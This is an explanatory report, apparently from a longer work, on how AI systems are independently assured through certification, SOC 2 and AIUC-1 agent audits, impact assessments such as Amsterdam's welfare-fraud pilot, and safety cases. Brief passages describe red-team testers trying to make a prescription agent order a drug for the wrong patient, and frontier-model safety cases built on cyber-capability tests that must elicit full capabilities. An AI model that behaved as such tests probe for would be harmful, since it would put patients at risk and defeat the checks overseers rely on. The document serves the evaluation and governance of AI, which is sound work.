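This process depends heavily on the auditor. Someone whose career has been in factory quality control could confirm that the app maker keeps a list of risks but not notice that its test recordings contain no regional accents. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), therefore adds requirements for certifiers to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says specific competence criteria are needed because this certification market is new. *New international standard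 sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), a summary by the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the difficulties particular to AI.

ISO/IEC 42006 also covers auditors' qualifications, how to calculate audit time and how to prepare certificates, according to GDPRLocal's *ISO IEC 42006 2025 Everything You Need to Know*. Rules on audit time matter because certifiers compete for clients, and one that spent two days on a job needing six could charge less than the others.

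Certifiers are gaining accreditation for this work. The UK's accreditation service was running a pilot in September 2025, and the American advisory firm Aprio gained accreditation in July 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

### Attestation and SOC 2

Accountants usually report on a particular claim instead of issuing a certificate. Under ISAE 3000, the assessor first checks that the criteria are suitable, then decides how large an error must be to matter to users and plans the work around where such errors are most likely. After gathering evidence, the assessor gives a favourable, qualified or adverse conclusion, or can decline to give one if there is too little evidence. PwC UK (2025) launched a service of this kind for controls over AI and keeps the service separate from its advisory work.

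American technology suppliers often commission a version called SOC 2. The supplier's managers describe their system and assert that its controls meet the AICPA's trust services criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the supplier chooses which of the others to include. In a Type 1 examination, the accountant judges the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 examination also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year.

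Suppose the app maker changed its model 60 times in a year and required staff to rerun the dose test before each change. An accountant picks 25 of the changes at random and finds a test record for every one. If staff had skipped five of the tests, the sample would have missed all five only about 6% of the time, so the accountant has fairly good evidence that staff nearly always ran the test. But a weak test with ten recordings could leave the same paperwork as a thorough one with 10,000, so the accountant would also have to examine the test itself. A SOC 2 report may also leave out suppliers' controls, including those of the firm that trained the base model.

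The AICPA has had to defend the quality of these reports. Technology vendors have made some of the work more efficient, but promises of "fast and easy" reports have raised doubts about credibility, according to Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. Journal of Accountancy also reports that the AICPA has since given guidance on SOC 2 risks to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria, and comments on the draft are due by 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

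### Pairing SOC 2 with tests of agents

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with some independence). AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025 with more than 50 controls for safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call the combination the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

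A company seeking AIUC-1 first chooses which agents to include, typically starting with those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's policies, safeguards and testing procedures, then help to close them, which raises a question about independence even if an outside firm does the audit. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Technical retests follow every quarter between annual audits.

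If the app maker let its agent order repeat prescriptions, an accountant doing a SOC 2 audit could check who had authority to change the agent's permissions, and technical testers could try to make the agent order a drug for the wrong patient. Both checks are needed. A company that updates its agent weekly will release about 13 versions between quarterly tests, so for most versions the hospital has to rely on the company's controls over changes.

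Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited to audit against AIUC-1, similarly argues for combining it with ISO/IEC 42001, which would cover governance while AIUC-1 covers the security of the agents. Sensiba stands to gain from that advice, but the division of work makes sense. There is little evidence on how well the AICPA's version works, since it is still in a pilot phase. Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

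### Turning judgement into a procedure

Standards still leave assessors to work out what to ask and how to grade the answers. Kim and colleagues developed a prototype to try to make this more consistent. It consists of a responsibility matrix, an interview protocol, a maturity matrix and a report template.

The responsibility matrix sets out how far leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities should be involved at each stage of a system's life. The stages run from choosing the problem to solve to monitoring the system in use. The assessor uses the matrix to decide which stages to ask each person about, takes questions from the interview protocol, and collects data, code, models and documents.

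The maturity matrix describes four levels of practice: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. Each topic has separate grades for process and outcome. For example, on the topic of whether the system fits the organisation's existing work, a team that has never considered how staff do the task today is lagging on process. If the old way of working is better in every relevant respect, the system is lagging on outcome. The assessor uses these grades to give the whole system one of four ratings and to recommend improvements based on the criteria for the next level up. The lowest rating means the assessor did not get enough access to judge. The other three range from falling short of baseline expectations to meeting best practice.

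The researchers tried the prototype on two systems. They interviewed four employees about a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already decommissioned. They also interviewed seven people, including three end users, about a public agency's tool to help allocate housing assistance, which was still in testing.

The interviews revealed serious problems. One of the document tagger's leaders said the business had pushed for the tool so it could show it was "doing something in the AI domain", despite little evidence that the project was feasible. A designer said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". An end user of the housing tool wanted concrete information about its effects but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and the same end user found it hard to answer questions about work done long before.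 Kim and colleagues concluded that an organisation with limited resources might gain most from assurance at the start of a project, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there.

They also gave a ten-minute presentation to six experts from financial services, a car company and a non-profit organisation, and asked for their opinions. Most thought the framework was comprehensive. Three warned that differences in assessors' skills or judgement, among other things, could cause errors. One found the framework too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose models. A lawyer at the car company could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

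A trial this small can show that the questions can uncover real problems, but not how many problems an assessor would miss or whether acting on the recommendations makes a system better. The researchers had used the document tagger interviews to help design the maturity matrix before applying it to the same tool, so only the housing tool was a fresh test of it. They collected no data, performance results or documents from either organisation, so the grading of outcomes was largely untested. They also interviewed nobody from the affected communities.

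A profession would also need to know whether two assessors working separately would give the same system the same grade. The trial did not test this, although Singapore's participants asked for such consistency. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and call for longer studies that compare teams using the framework with teams that don't. Their funders included a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells AI assurance.

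### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government is trying to create the profession that this view depends on. According to its September 2025 roadmap, the country's AI assurance market has more than 524 companies, which employed an estimated 12,500 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Third-party assessors are a relatively small part of that market. The government thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country overcomes barriers to using AI. Reaching that figure would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years, so it is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

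The government identifies four barriers to a trusted market. The quality of services is unclear, and the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance come from organisations that the national accreditation service has not accredited. Firms struggle to hire people who understand machine learning, law, governance and standards. Assessors often can't get the information they need from clients. Innovation is slow because there are few places for assessors and developers to do research together and little commercial incentive to pay for it.

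The government considered three routes to better quality.

| Route | What it covers | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | Individual assessors, through certification or registration | Customers can see that a firm employs qualified people | Depends on training and on agreement about the skills needed |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms provide a more consistent service | Slow and costly, and may fix methods before experts agree on them |
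| Accreditation | The assurance firm | The firm gains a recognised mark of competence | Few suitable standards exist |

It chose professionalisation because it judged the market too immature to get the full benefit of process certification or accreditation. Process certification can be slow and expensive. In cyber security, approval under one established scheme, the Common Criteria, took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost. General requirements for accreditation would be hard to write because assurance firms offer such varied services.

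The same immaturity affects professionalisation. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing, and firms were training their own staff because practical courses were scarce and expensive. The government accepts that it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately. But a code of ethics and a list of necessary skills can be introduced before a full licensing scheme, whereas an accreditor needs a standard before it can start work. The government suggests starting with auditors, whose part of the market is relatively mature.

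The consortium responsible for this work launched in June 2026, chaired by BCS and supported by DSIT. Its first-year tasks match those in the roadmap: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information assessors need from clients. A professional certification scheme would come later, so it will be some time before hospitals can look for a certified auditor.

The government also promised £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In its June account of the programme, techUK says the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are responsible for the innovation and measurement work, but it reports no grants from the fund.

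### A sound organisation and an unsafe model

The main objection to this view, and the starting point for supporters of testing, is that a certified company can still sell an unsafe product. Under ISO/IEC 42001, each company decides what level of risk it will accept. One certified app maker might tolerate one error in every 1,000 summaries, and another only one in 100,000. A hospital that saw only their certificates could not tell which company had the stricter limit.

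Supporters also lack good evidence on how much sound management reduces failures. Kim and colleagues treat the connection as a "widely accepted premise" and say that proving it would take long studies across several fields. The premise is plausible, since a company that always reruns its dose test should catch more errors than one that often forgets. But nobody can use it to estimate the app's failure rate.

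Defenders can reply that they never meant a management certificate to provide assurance about a particular model. The UK government left the certification of AI products outside its roadmap and described its plans for assessors as a complement to any such scheme. A clean test result in February doesn't show that anyone will repeat the test when the model changes in March, but an auditor who has examined the company's record of past changes can give some assurance that someone will.

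They can also point to what happens when nobody sets rules for assessors. In September 2026 some of the largest AI companies joined a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to check their safeguards. The accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, according to Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026), an article by the head of a firm that sells AI assurance and was the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with checks of very different rigour. Desai has a commercial interest in stricter rules. The same gap would also weaken a system that relied on tests, since the accord leaves the choice of testers just as open.

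This reply justifies having professional auditors, but their certificates don't replace test results. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals know different things, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. The hospital should ask the app maker for its certificate, its measured rate of wrong doses and the limit it has set on that rate. The hospital can then use the audit to judge whether the company is likely to keep to that limit after the next update.

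## The view that assessment should start from the people affected

When a hospital asks the app maker for its certificate, its rate of wrong doses and its limit on that rate, the hospital has chosen all the questions. Patients might have asked something else, such as whether people who refuse to be recorded wait longer to see a doctor. If nobody at the hospital or the app maker thinks of that question, no tester will measure waiting times, and the app can pass every check even if those patients do wait longer.

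Some researchers and civil society groups want the people an AI system affects to help decide what assessors look for, before anyone picks a test or a standard. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Abeba Birhane, who study how to hold AI companies to account, argue for versions of this view. So do the Ada Lovelace Institute and two American organisations, the research institute Data & Society and the civil rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT).

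### Why the choice of criteria matters

A company that hires an auditor agrees the scope with that auditor, and neither has much reason to include harms to other people. The auditor's independence does not solve this, because an honest auditor can check that error rates differ by no more than two points between accent groups without ever asking about patients who refused to be recorded. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people" or protect AI companies more than people.

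Affected people also know things that assessors don't. Someone who lives on benefits knows what a payment three weeks late does to a household, which helps in judging how serious a wrongful investigation is. Some of their objections are to building the system at all, and testing how accurately a program predicts welfare fraud can't settle whether a city should be predicting it.

### How an impact assessment works

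An impact assessment is the usual way to bring in these concerns. Suppose the hospital carries one out on the transcription app. Staff first describe which clinics will record visits, what the summaries are for and who reads them. They then list the people affected, including patients, relatives who speak during visits and typists whose jobs may change.

For each group, staff estimate the possible harms. If 3% of 50,000 patients a year refuse recording and each waits 20 minutes longer, 1,500 people lose a total of 500 hours. The hospital then chooses mitigations, such as keeping a typist for those patients. It publishes the assessment so that others can challenge it, and revisits it when the app changes or staff learn something new from complaints.

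Patients could contribute at every step, but staff could also complete the whole document without speaking to a patient. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) breaks the assessment process into ten components, including harms and redress, and explores how each can fail.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada began requiring federal institutions to carry out impact assessments in 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit. Officials complete a questionnaire when design begins and again before launch. They publish the second version and must review it on a schedule, as well as whenever the system's functions or scope change.

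The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Up to 55 of those points come from questions about data, and up to 52 from questions about effects on matters such as rights, health and income. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department will manage the risks. A department that scores at least 80% on these questions deducts 15% from its risk score.

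The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels: Level I (little or no impact) up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75% and Level IV (very high) up to 100%. Each level has its own duties, shown here from the directive's April 2023 text.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, with published findings | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
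| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus a description of the system, its training data and any audit results | Same as Level III |
| Human role in decisions | None required | None required | A human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check on completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the institution | Treasury Board |

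A fourth review of the directive was nearing completion in 2025, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), so some details may have changed.

The scoring can produce odd results. Suppose a benefits system gets 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 the department deducts 13.5 risk points, which lowers the score to 45% and moves the system to Level II, where no human has to make the final decision. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that has not found out how its system might harm people can end up with a lower risk score than one that has.

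A department can earn at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points for consultation. If it consulted nobody but got full marks for everything else, it would score 87% and still get the deduction. In its guide to the expert reviews, the Government of Canada (2025) recommends including affected groups in consultations "where possible" from Level II upwards.

The department that wants the system also answers the questions in the impact assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance model record that officials expect it to reduce a backlog by helping staff deal with the most significant cases first. They may well be right, but a claimant whose case the model ranks last might describe its effects differently.

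### Assessments in Europe and under ISO

Two European laws require impact assessments. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, offers voluntary guidance on impact assessment to any organisation.

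| Assessment | Who carries it out | Part played by affected people | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Federal institutions | Consulting them earns points | The public |
| Data protection impact assessment | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | It must seek their views "where appropriate" | The organisation, and the regulator if a high risk remains |
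| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | The deployer must identify the groups affected, but Article 27 does not require it to consult them | The market surveillance authority |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that chooses to use it | The guidance covers effects on individuals and society | Whoever the organisation decides to tell |

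None of them gives affected people a veto. They also overlap, and a deployer can build its fundamental rights assessment on a data protection assessment it has already done. The Dutch government piloted its own assessment for fundamental rights and algorithms. The pilot report (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) recommended clarifying how that assessment relates to the others and exploring whether to align it with Article 27. It also urged municipalities that use the same algorithm to share their work.

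### Audits without the company's consent

An impact assessment needs an organisation willing to write one, but outside auditors can sometimes test a product without the company's help. They open an ordinary customer account, submit inputs for which they know the right answers, and compare error rates between groups. The company cannot narrow the audit's scope or suppress the report. However, the auditors see only the product's outputs and may breach its terms of service.

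The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which reports 2017 tests of commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one existing set of test photographs, so a program could misclassify them and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru instead collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled them by gender and skin type.

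The programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, classified 88% to 94% of the faces correctly. *Gender Shades* reports that darker-skinned women made up 21% of the photographs but 61% to 72% of the errors.

The researchers sent the companies a version of the paper without company names in December 2017, and named them publicly in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added Amazon and Kairos.

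| Company | Named in the first audit | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error, all faces, 2017 | Error, all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

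IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, so it probably prompted at least some of their improvement, though the data cannot show how much. The table is weaker evidence that naming companies works. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as fast from a worse start. They are also a weak comparison group, because there are only two of them and the researchers did not choose them at random.

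IBM's response also shows why it matters who chooses the measure. Its own version of the test gave an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the follow-up, because IBM counted only answers in which its program was more than 99% confident. To address the problem, IBM also built a more varied dataset from photographs on the website Flickr, without giving the people who uploaded them a chance to consent. Because the audit had measured accuracy but not privacy, IBM could improve its accuracy in a way that reduced privacy.

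Researchers have since applied outside auditing to newer systems. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) uses a crowd of auditors to look for bias in AI agents. In one of the most revealing recent audits, the city of Amsterdam cooperated by letting journalists examine a system it had tried hard to make fair.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers already made that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find real errors in a larger share of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes what happened.

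The program gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. It did not use gender or nationality. The city completed data protection, human rights and AI impact assessments, according to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

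Officials first presented their plan for the algorithm in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Its members persuaded the officials to use fewer variables and to leave out age, but in March 2022 the council wrote that "such an experiment affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

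The city went ahead with its bias tests. It had to choose among several competing definitions of fairness, and decided to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The model's first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western ones.

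Data scientists then changed how much weight each past case carried in the training data, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers showed a different bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

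The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off score was too low, since more than half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversal is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about one person in ten, the 95% interval for that 22% gap would run from 9% less likely to 64% more likely.

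Lighthouse Reports found another bias by sending its own tests to the city, which ran them on the confidential data. The model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and the adjustment for nationality had widened the gap. The city had not compared parents with non-parents.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract.

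The pilot gave some support to the council's fear that the system would discriminate. But the council's objections had not stopped the project, and the city changed its plans only after testing the model on real applications. Better results would not have resolved the council's main complaint, which was about using an algorithm on people who were mostly honest.

Stopping the pilot also meant returning to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased in its own analysis. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, agrees that the old system discriminated and says the council had always said so. An impact assessment that examines only the new system will miss this earlier bias, so it should compare the system with whatever people would otherwise face.

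The Dutch Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use, but its entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists more equal treatment and better detection among the system's advantages. Anyone relying on the entry would see the benefits the city hoped for before the pilot.

### Whether impact assessments change decisions

Amsterdam's assessments and consultations changed the model but not the decision to try it, probably in part because of the timing. Officials had worked on Smart Check for about two years before they presented it to the Participation Council, and elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

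Late assessment was a problem for governments long before AI. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments* reviews research on several kinds of assessment and reports that a number of studies found assessments were done after the key policy decisions. Some health impact assessments never reached the decision-makers because they were not finished in time.

Canadian institutions had published only 18 assessments by spring 2024, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The government's first AI register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems. A compliance rate cannot be calculated from these figures, because the directive covers only decisions about clients and 86% of the registered systems are for internal use.

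*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry in that register. The entries described technical capabilities but usually left out how much discretion staff kept, what training they needed and how they dealt with uncertain results. The paper warns that such registers could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise", in which people can see a system but cannot contest it. The study did not cover the impact assessments, but they also depend on departments to describe their own systems.

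Supporters of impact assessment know about these weaknesses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms*, which draws on a trial with the NHS AI Lab in British healthcare, calls the assessments a useful tool but sets out questions to consider before wider adoption. Measuring the effect of assessments would require comparing similar projects with and without one, and neither Amsterdam's experience nor Canada's provides such a comparison.

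### Who can speak for the people affected

*Automatically disadvantaged?*, the Max Planck Society's summary of a study of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions, suggests that officials would often be wrong if they guessed what affected people think instead of asking them. People who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Offering a right of appeal increased recipients' trust only slightly.

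Asking a committee is better than guessing what the people affected want, but the committee may not speak for all of them. Amsterdam's 15 council members represented the interests of about 35,000 welfare recipients. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have backed Smart Check because its members were so afraid of another scandal. That fear was reasonable after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and it came from experience that the consultants lacked. But the city had projected that the program would save up to 125 people from debt collection, and those people would have had an interest in its success.

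Participation also takes time and money, often from people who have little of either. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) describe a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California, and ask who pays for such work and how organisations respond to the evidence it produces. An organisation that pays for its own assessment gains some of the influence over the panel that it has over a hired auditor.

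A panel has a stronger claim to identify harms than to accept them on behalf of others. If three patients tell the hospital that people who refuse recording wait longer, staff can check the waiting times even if the three aren't typical. But the three can't decide for the other 1,497 patients that a longer wait is acceptable.

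## The view that developers should argue a reviewed safety case

By now the hospital might have error-free results from a dose test, the app maker's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a list of patients' concerns. It would still have to decide whether to switch the app on, without an explanation of why the evidence as a whole is good enough. Safety engineers think the developer should give its customers that explanation in writing, stating exactly what it claims about the app and under what conditions, and arguing from the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They think a reviewer should then look for flaws in the argument.

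The main supporters of these safety cases include the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy and the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Since 2024, researchers who worry about the most capable AI models have adopted the method too.

### Why evidence needs an argument

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses how to meet it and argues that it has done so. Supporters think this suits fast-changing industries, where detailed rules soon fall behind the technology.

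They also doubt that a product is safe just because nobody has seen it fail. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests, and that flight tests are one part of the argument for their safety.

The other reason for writing the argument down is that mistakes often lie in how pieces of evidence are combined. The tester may have measured the app correctly and the auditor may have described the hospital's procedures accurately, but the two findings may not fit together as the buyer assumes.

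### A small case for the hospital app

Suppose the hospital has checked its typists' letters and found a wrong dose in about one in 5,000. It requires the app to make this error at most half as often, which means no more than five wrong doses a year over 50,000 visits. The app maker then submits this case.

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | No more than one summary in 10,000 enters the patient record with a wrong dose | The three subclaims below |
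| Context | The current version of the app, in adult clinics, with a doctor signing every summary | Product description and clinic procedures |
| Subclaim 1 | No more than one draft in 1,000 contains a wrong dose | No errors in 3,000 independent test recordings |
| Subclaim 2 | Doctors catch at least nine in ten wrong doses before they sign | In a trial, doctors caught 190 of 200 wrong doses that testers had planted |
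| Subclaim 3 | Updates do not raise the error rate | An auditor's sample of records shows that staff repeat the dose test before each update |

The first two figures are limits at 95% confidence. The first is three divided by the number of trials run without a failure. The argument step multiplies the two figures. If one draft in 1,000 is wrong and doctors miss one wrong dose in ten, one summary in 10,000 goes into the record with an error.

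Bloomfield and Rushby want steps like this to be deductive as far as possible, so that if the subclaims are true, the top claim must be true. The multiplication isn't deductive, because it works only if doctors in the clinics are as careful as the doctors in the trial. The app maker should have stated this as a further subclaim and provided evidence for it.

A reviewer looks for such gaps by listing defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a month of clinic records with 20 wrong doses. An undercutting defeater removes the reason for believing a claim without showing that the claim is false. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend actively searching for defeaters, including counterclaims and whole countercases, because people who write a case tend to look for evidence that they are right.

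| Possible defeater | What the reviewer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The test recordings may contain too few regional accents | The mix of accents matches the clinics' patients | Resolved |
| The scoring program may overlook wrong units, such as milligrams for micrograms | It catches all 50 that the reviewer plants | Resolved |
| Doctors in the trial checked each summary straight after the visit, and clinics may work differently | Doctors sign 30% of summaries at the end of the day | Succeeds |
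| The base model's supplier may change it without notice | The contract forbids this, but the app maker cannot fully check | Remains as a stated doubt |

To see how much late signing matters, the reviewer repeats the trial with doctors who read the summaries hours later. They catch only 140 of 200 planted errors, because they no longer remember what they said. For these summaries, the estimate rises to three wrong doses in 10,000. With 30% of summaries signed late, the estimate for the whole hospital is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3, or 1.6 in 10,000, which is over the limit.

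This is an undercutting defeater. The top claim could still be true, because the app's true error rate may be far below one in 1,000, but the case no longer supports it. The app maker has to narrow the claim to summaries that a doctor signs within, say, an hour of the visit. For the other 30%, the hospital needs another safeguard, such as having the doctor replay the recording of each dose, and a new trial to test it. Neither the dose test nor the certificate would have revealed this problem.

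A developer may need to reduce a risk further even if it is already within the limit. British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which Feakins and colleagues explain as reducing them until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the app maker could highlight every dose in bold with almost no effort, it would need a good reason not to.

### York's method for machine learning

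York's group has turned this approach into AMLAS, a procedure for machine-learning components. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide it into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Developers gather evidence while they build the component, and at each stage they fill in a template for part of the argument. If verification reveals a weakness, they go back to the data, the training or even the requirements.

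Much of the work is translating a real-world danger into something an engineer can measure. In one of the guidance's examples, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct positions. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around a person in an image be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The process also produces a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence.

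In a medical example from Habli and colleagues, the method led to a design change. A model had learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden dose changes can harm these patients. The researchers found that the model would recommend one in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. They gave the model information about the relative change in dose, added a penalty for large changes and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8%. This is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and a comparison with past cases cannot show whether patients would do better.

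AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. It takes the component's safety requirements from an earlier analysis of the whole system, and its argument includes an explicit assumption that this analysis was right. An AMLAS case for the transcription model could therefore be sound even if doctors signed summaries hours late. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to allow for human oversight and for people's tendency to trust machines too much, but the full argument about doctors belongs in the case for the whole system.

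York's 2025 work, the "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded" (BIG) argument, sets out how to build that larger case. Its top level is an ethical argument that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. An argument about the whole system supports the ethical argument, and arguments about each AI model support the system argument. BIG has separate templates for single-purpose and general-purpose models, which developers can link when they build one kind of model on the other, as the app maker does.

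One ethical subclaim is that no group bears only risk and gets no benefit. If patients who refuse recording wait longer for a doctor, that would be a defeater for the subclaim. The BIG argument can therefore include what affected people know, but someone still has to ask them.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Unlike a hospital app with a known use, a frontier model may be built into thousands of products. AI researchers have therefore written safety cases about what a model could do in any setting, especially whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes 16 arguments that developers might use. It rates each on how practical it is, how much confidence it could provide and whether it would still work for very powerful systems, and gives none the top rating on all three.

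The simplest argument in a safety case is an inability argument, which claims that the model cannot cause the harm. The UK's AI Security Institute began sketching safety cases in 2024, and that November it helped to publish a template for an inability argument about cyber attacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts from the claim that a model's cyber abilities pose no unacceptable risk. The developer identifies ways attackers might use the model, chooses tasks to represent each one, and decides how to run the tests. The results then support claims about particular kinds of attack.

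Feakins and colleagues find that the template lacks an argument linking its evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyber attack. A developer would need to argue, for example, that the test tasks cover the attacks that matter and that the testers elicited the model's full capabilities. Without such an argument, a reviewer has little to challenge except the scores.

Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) expected early cases to rely on them, but warned that developers would later have to argue that a dangerous ability would not lead to unacceptable harm. That is much harder to show, and the possible harm will be greater by then.

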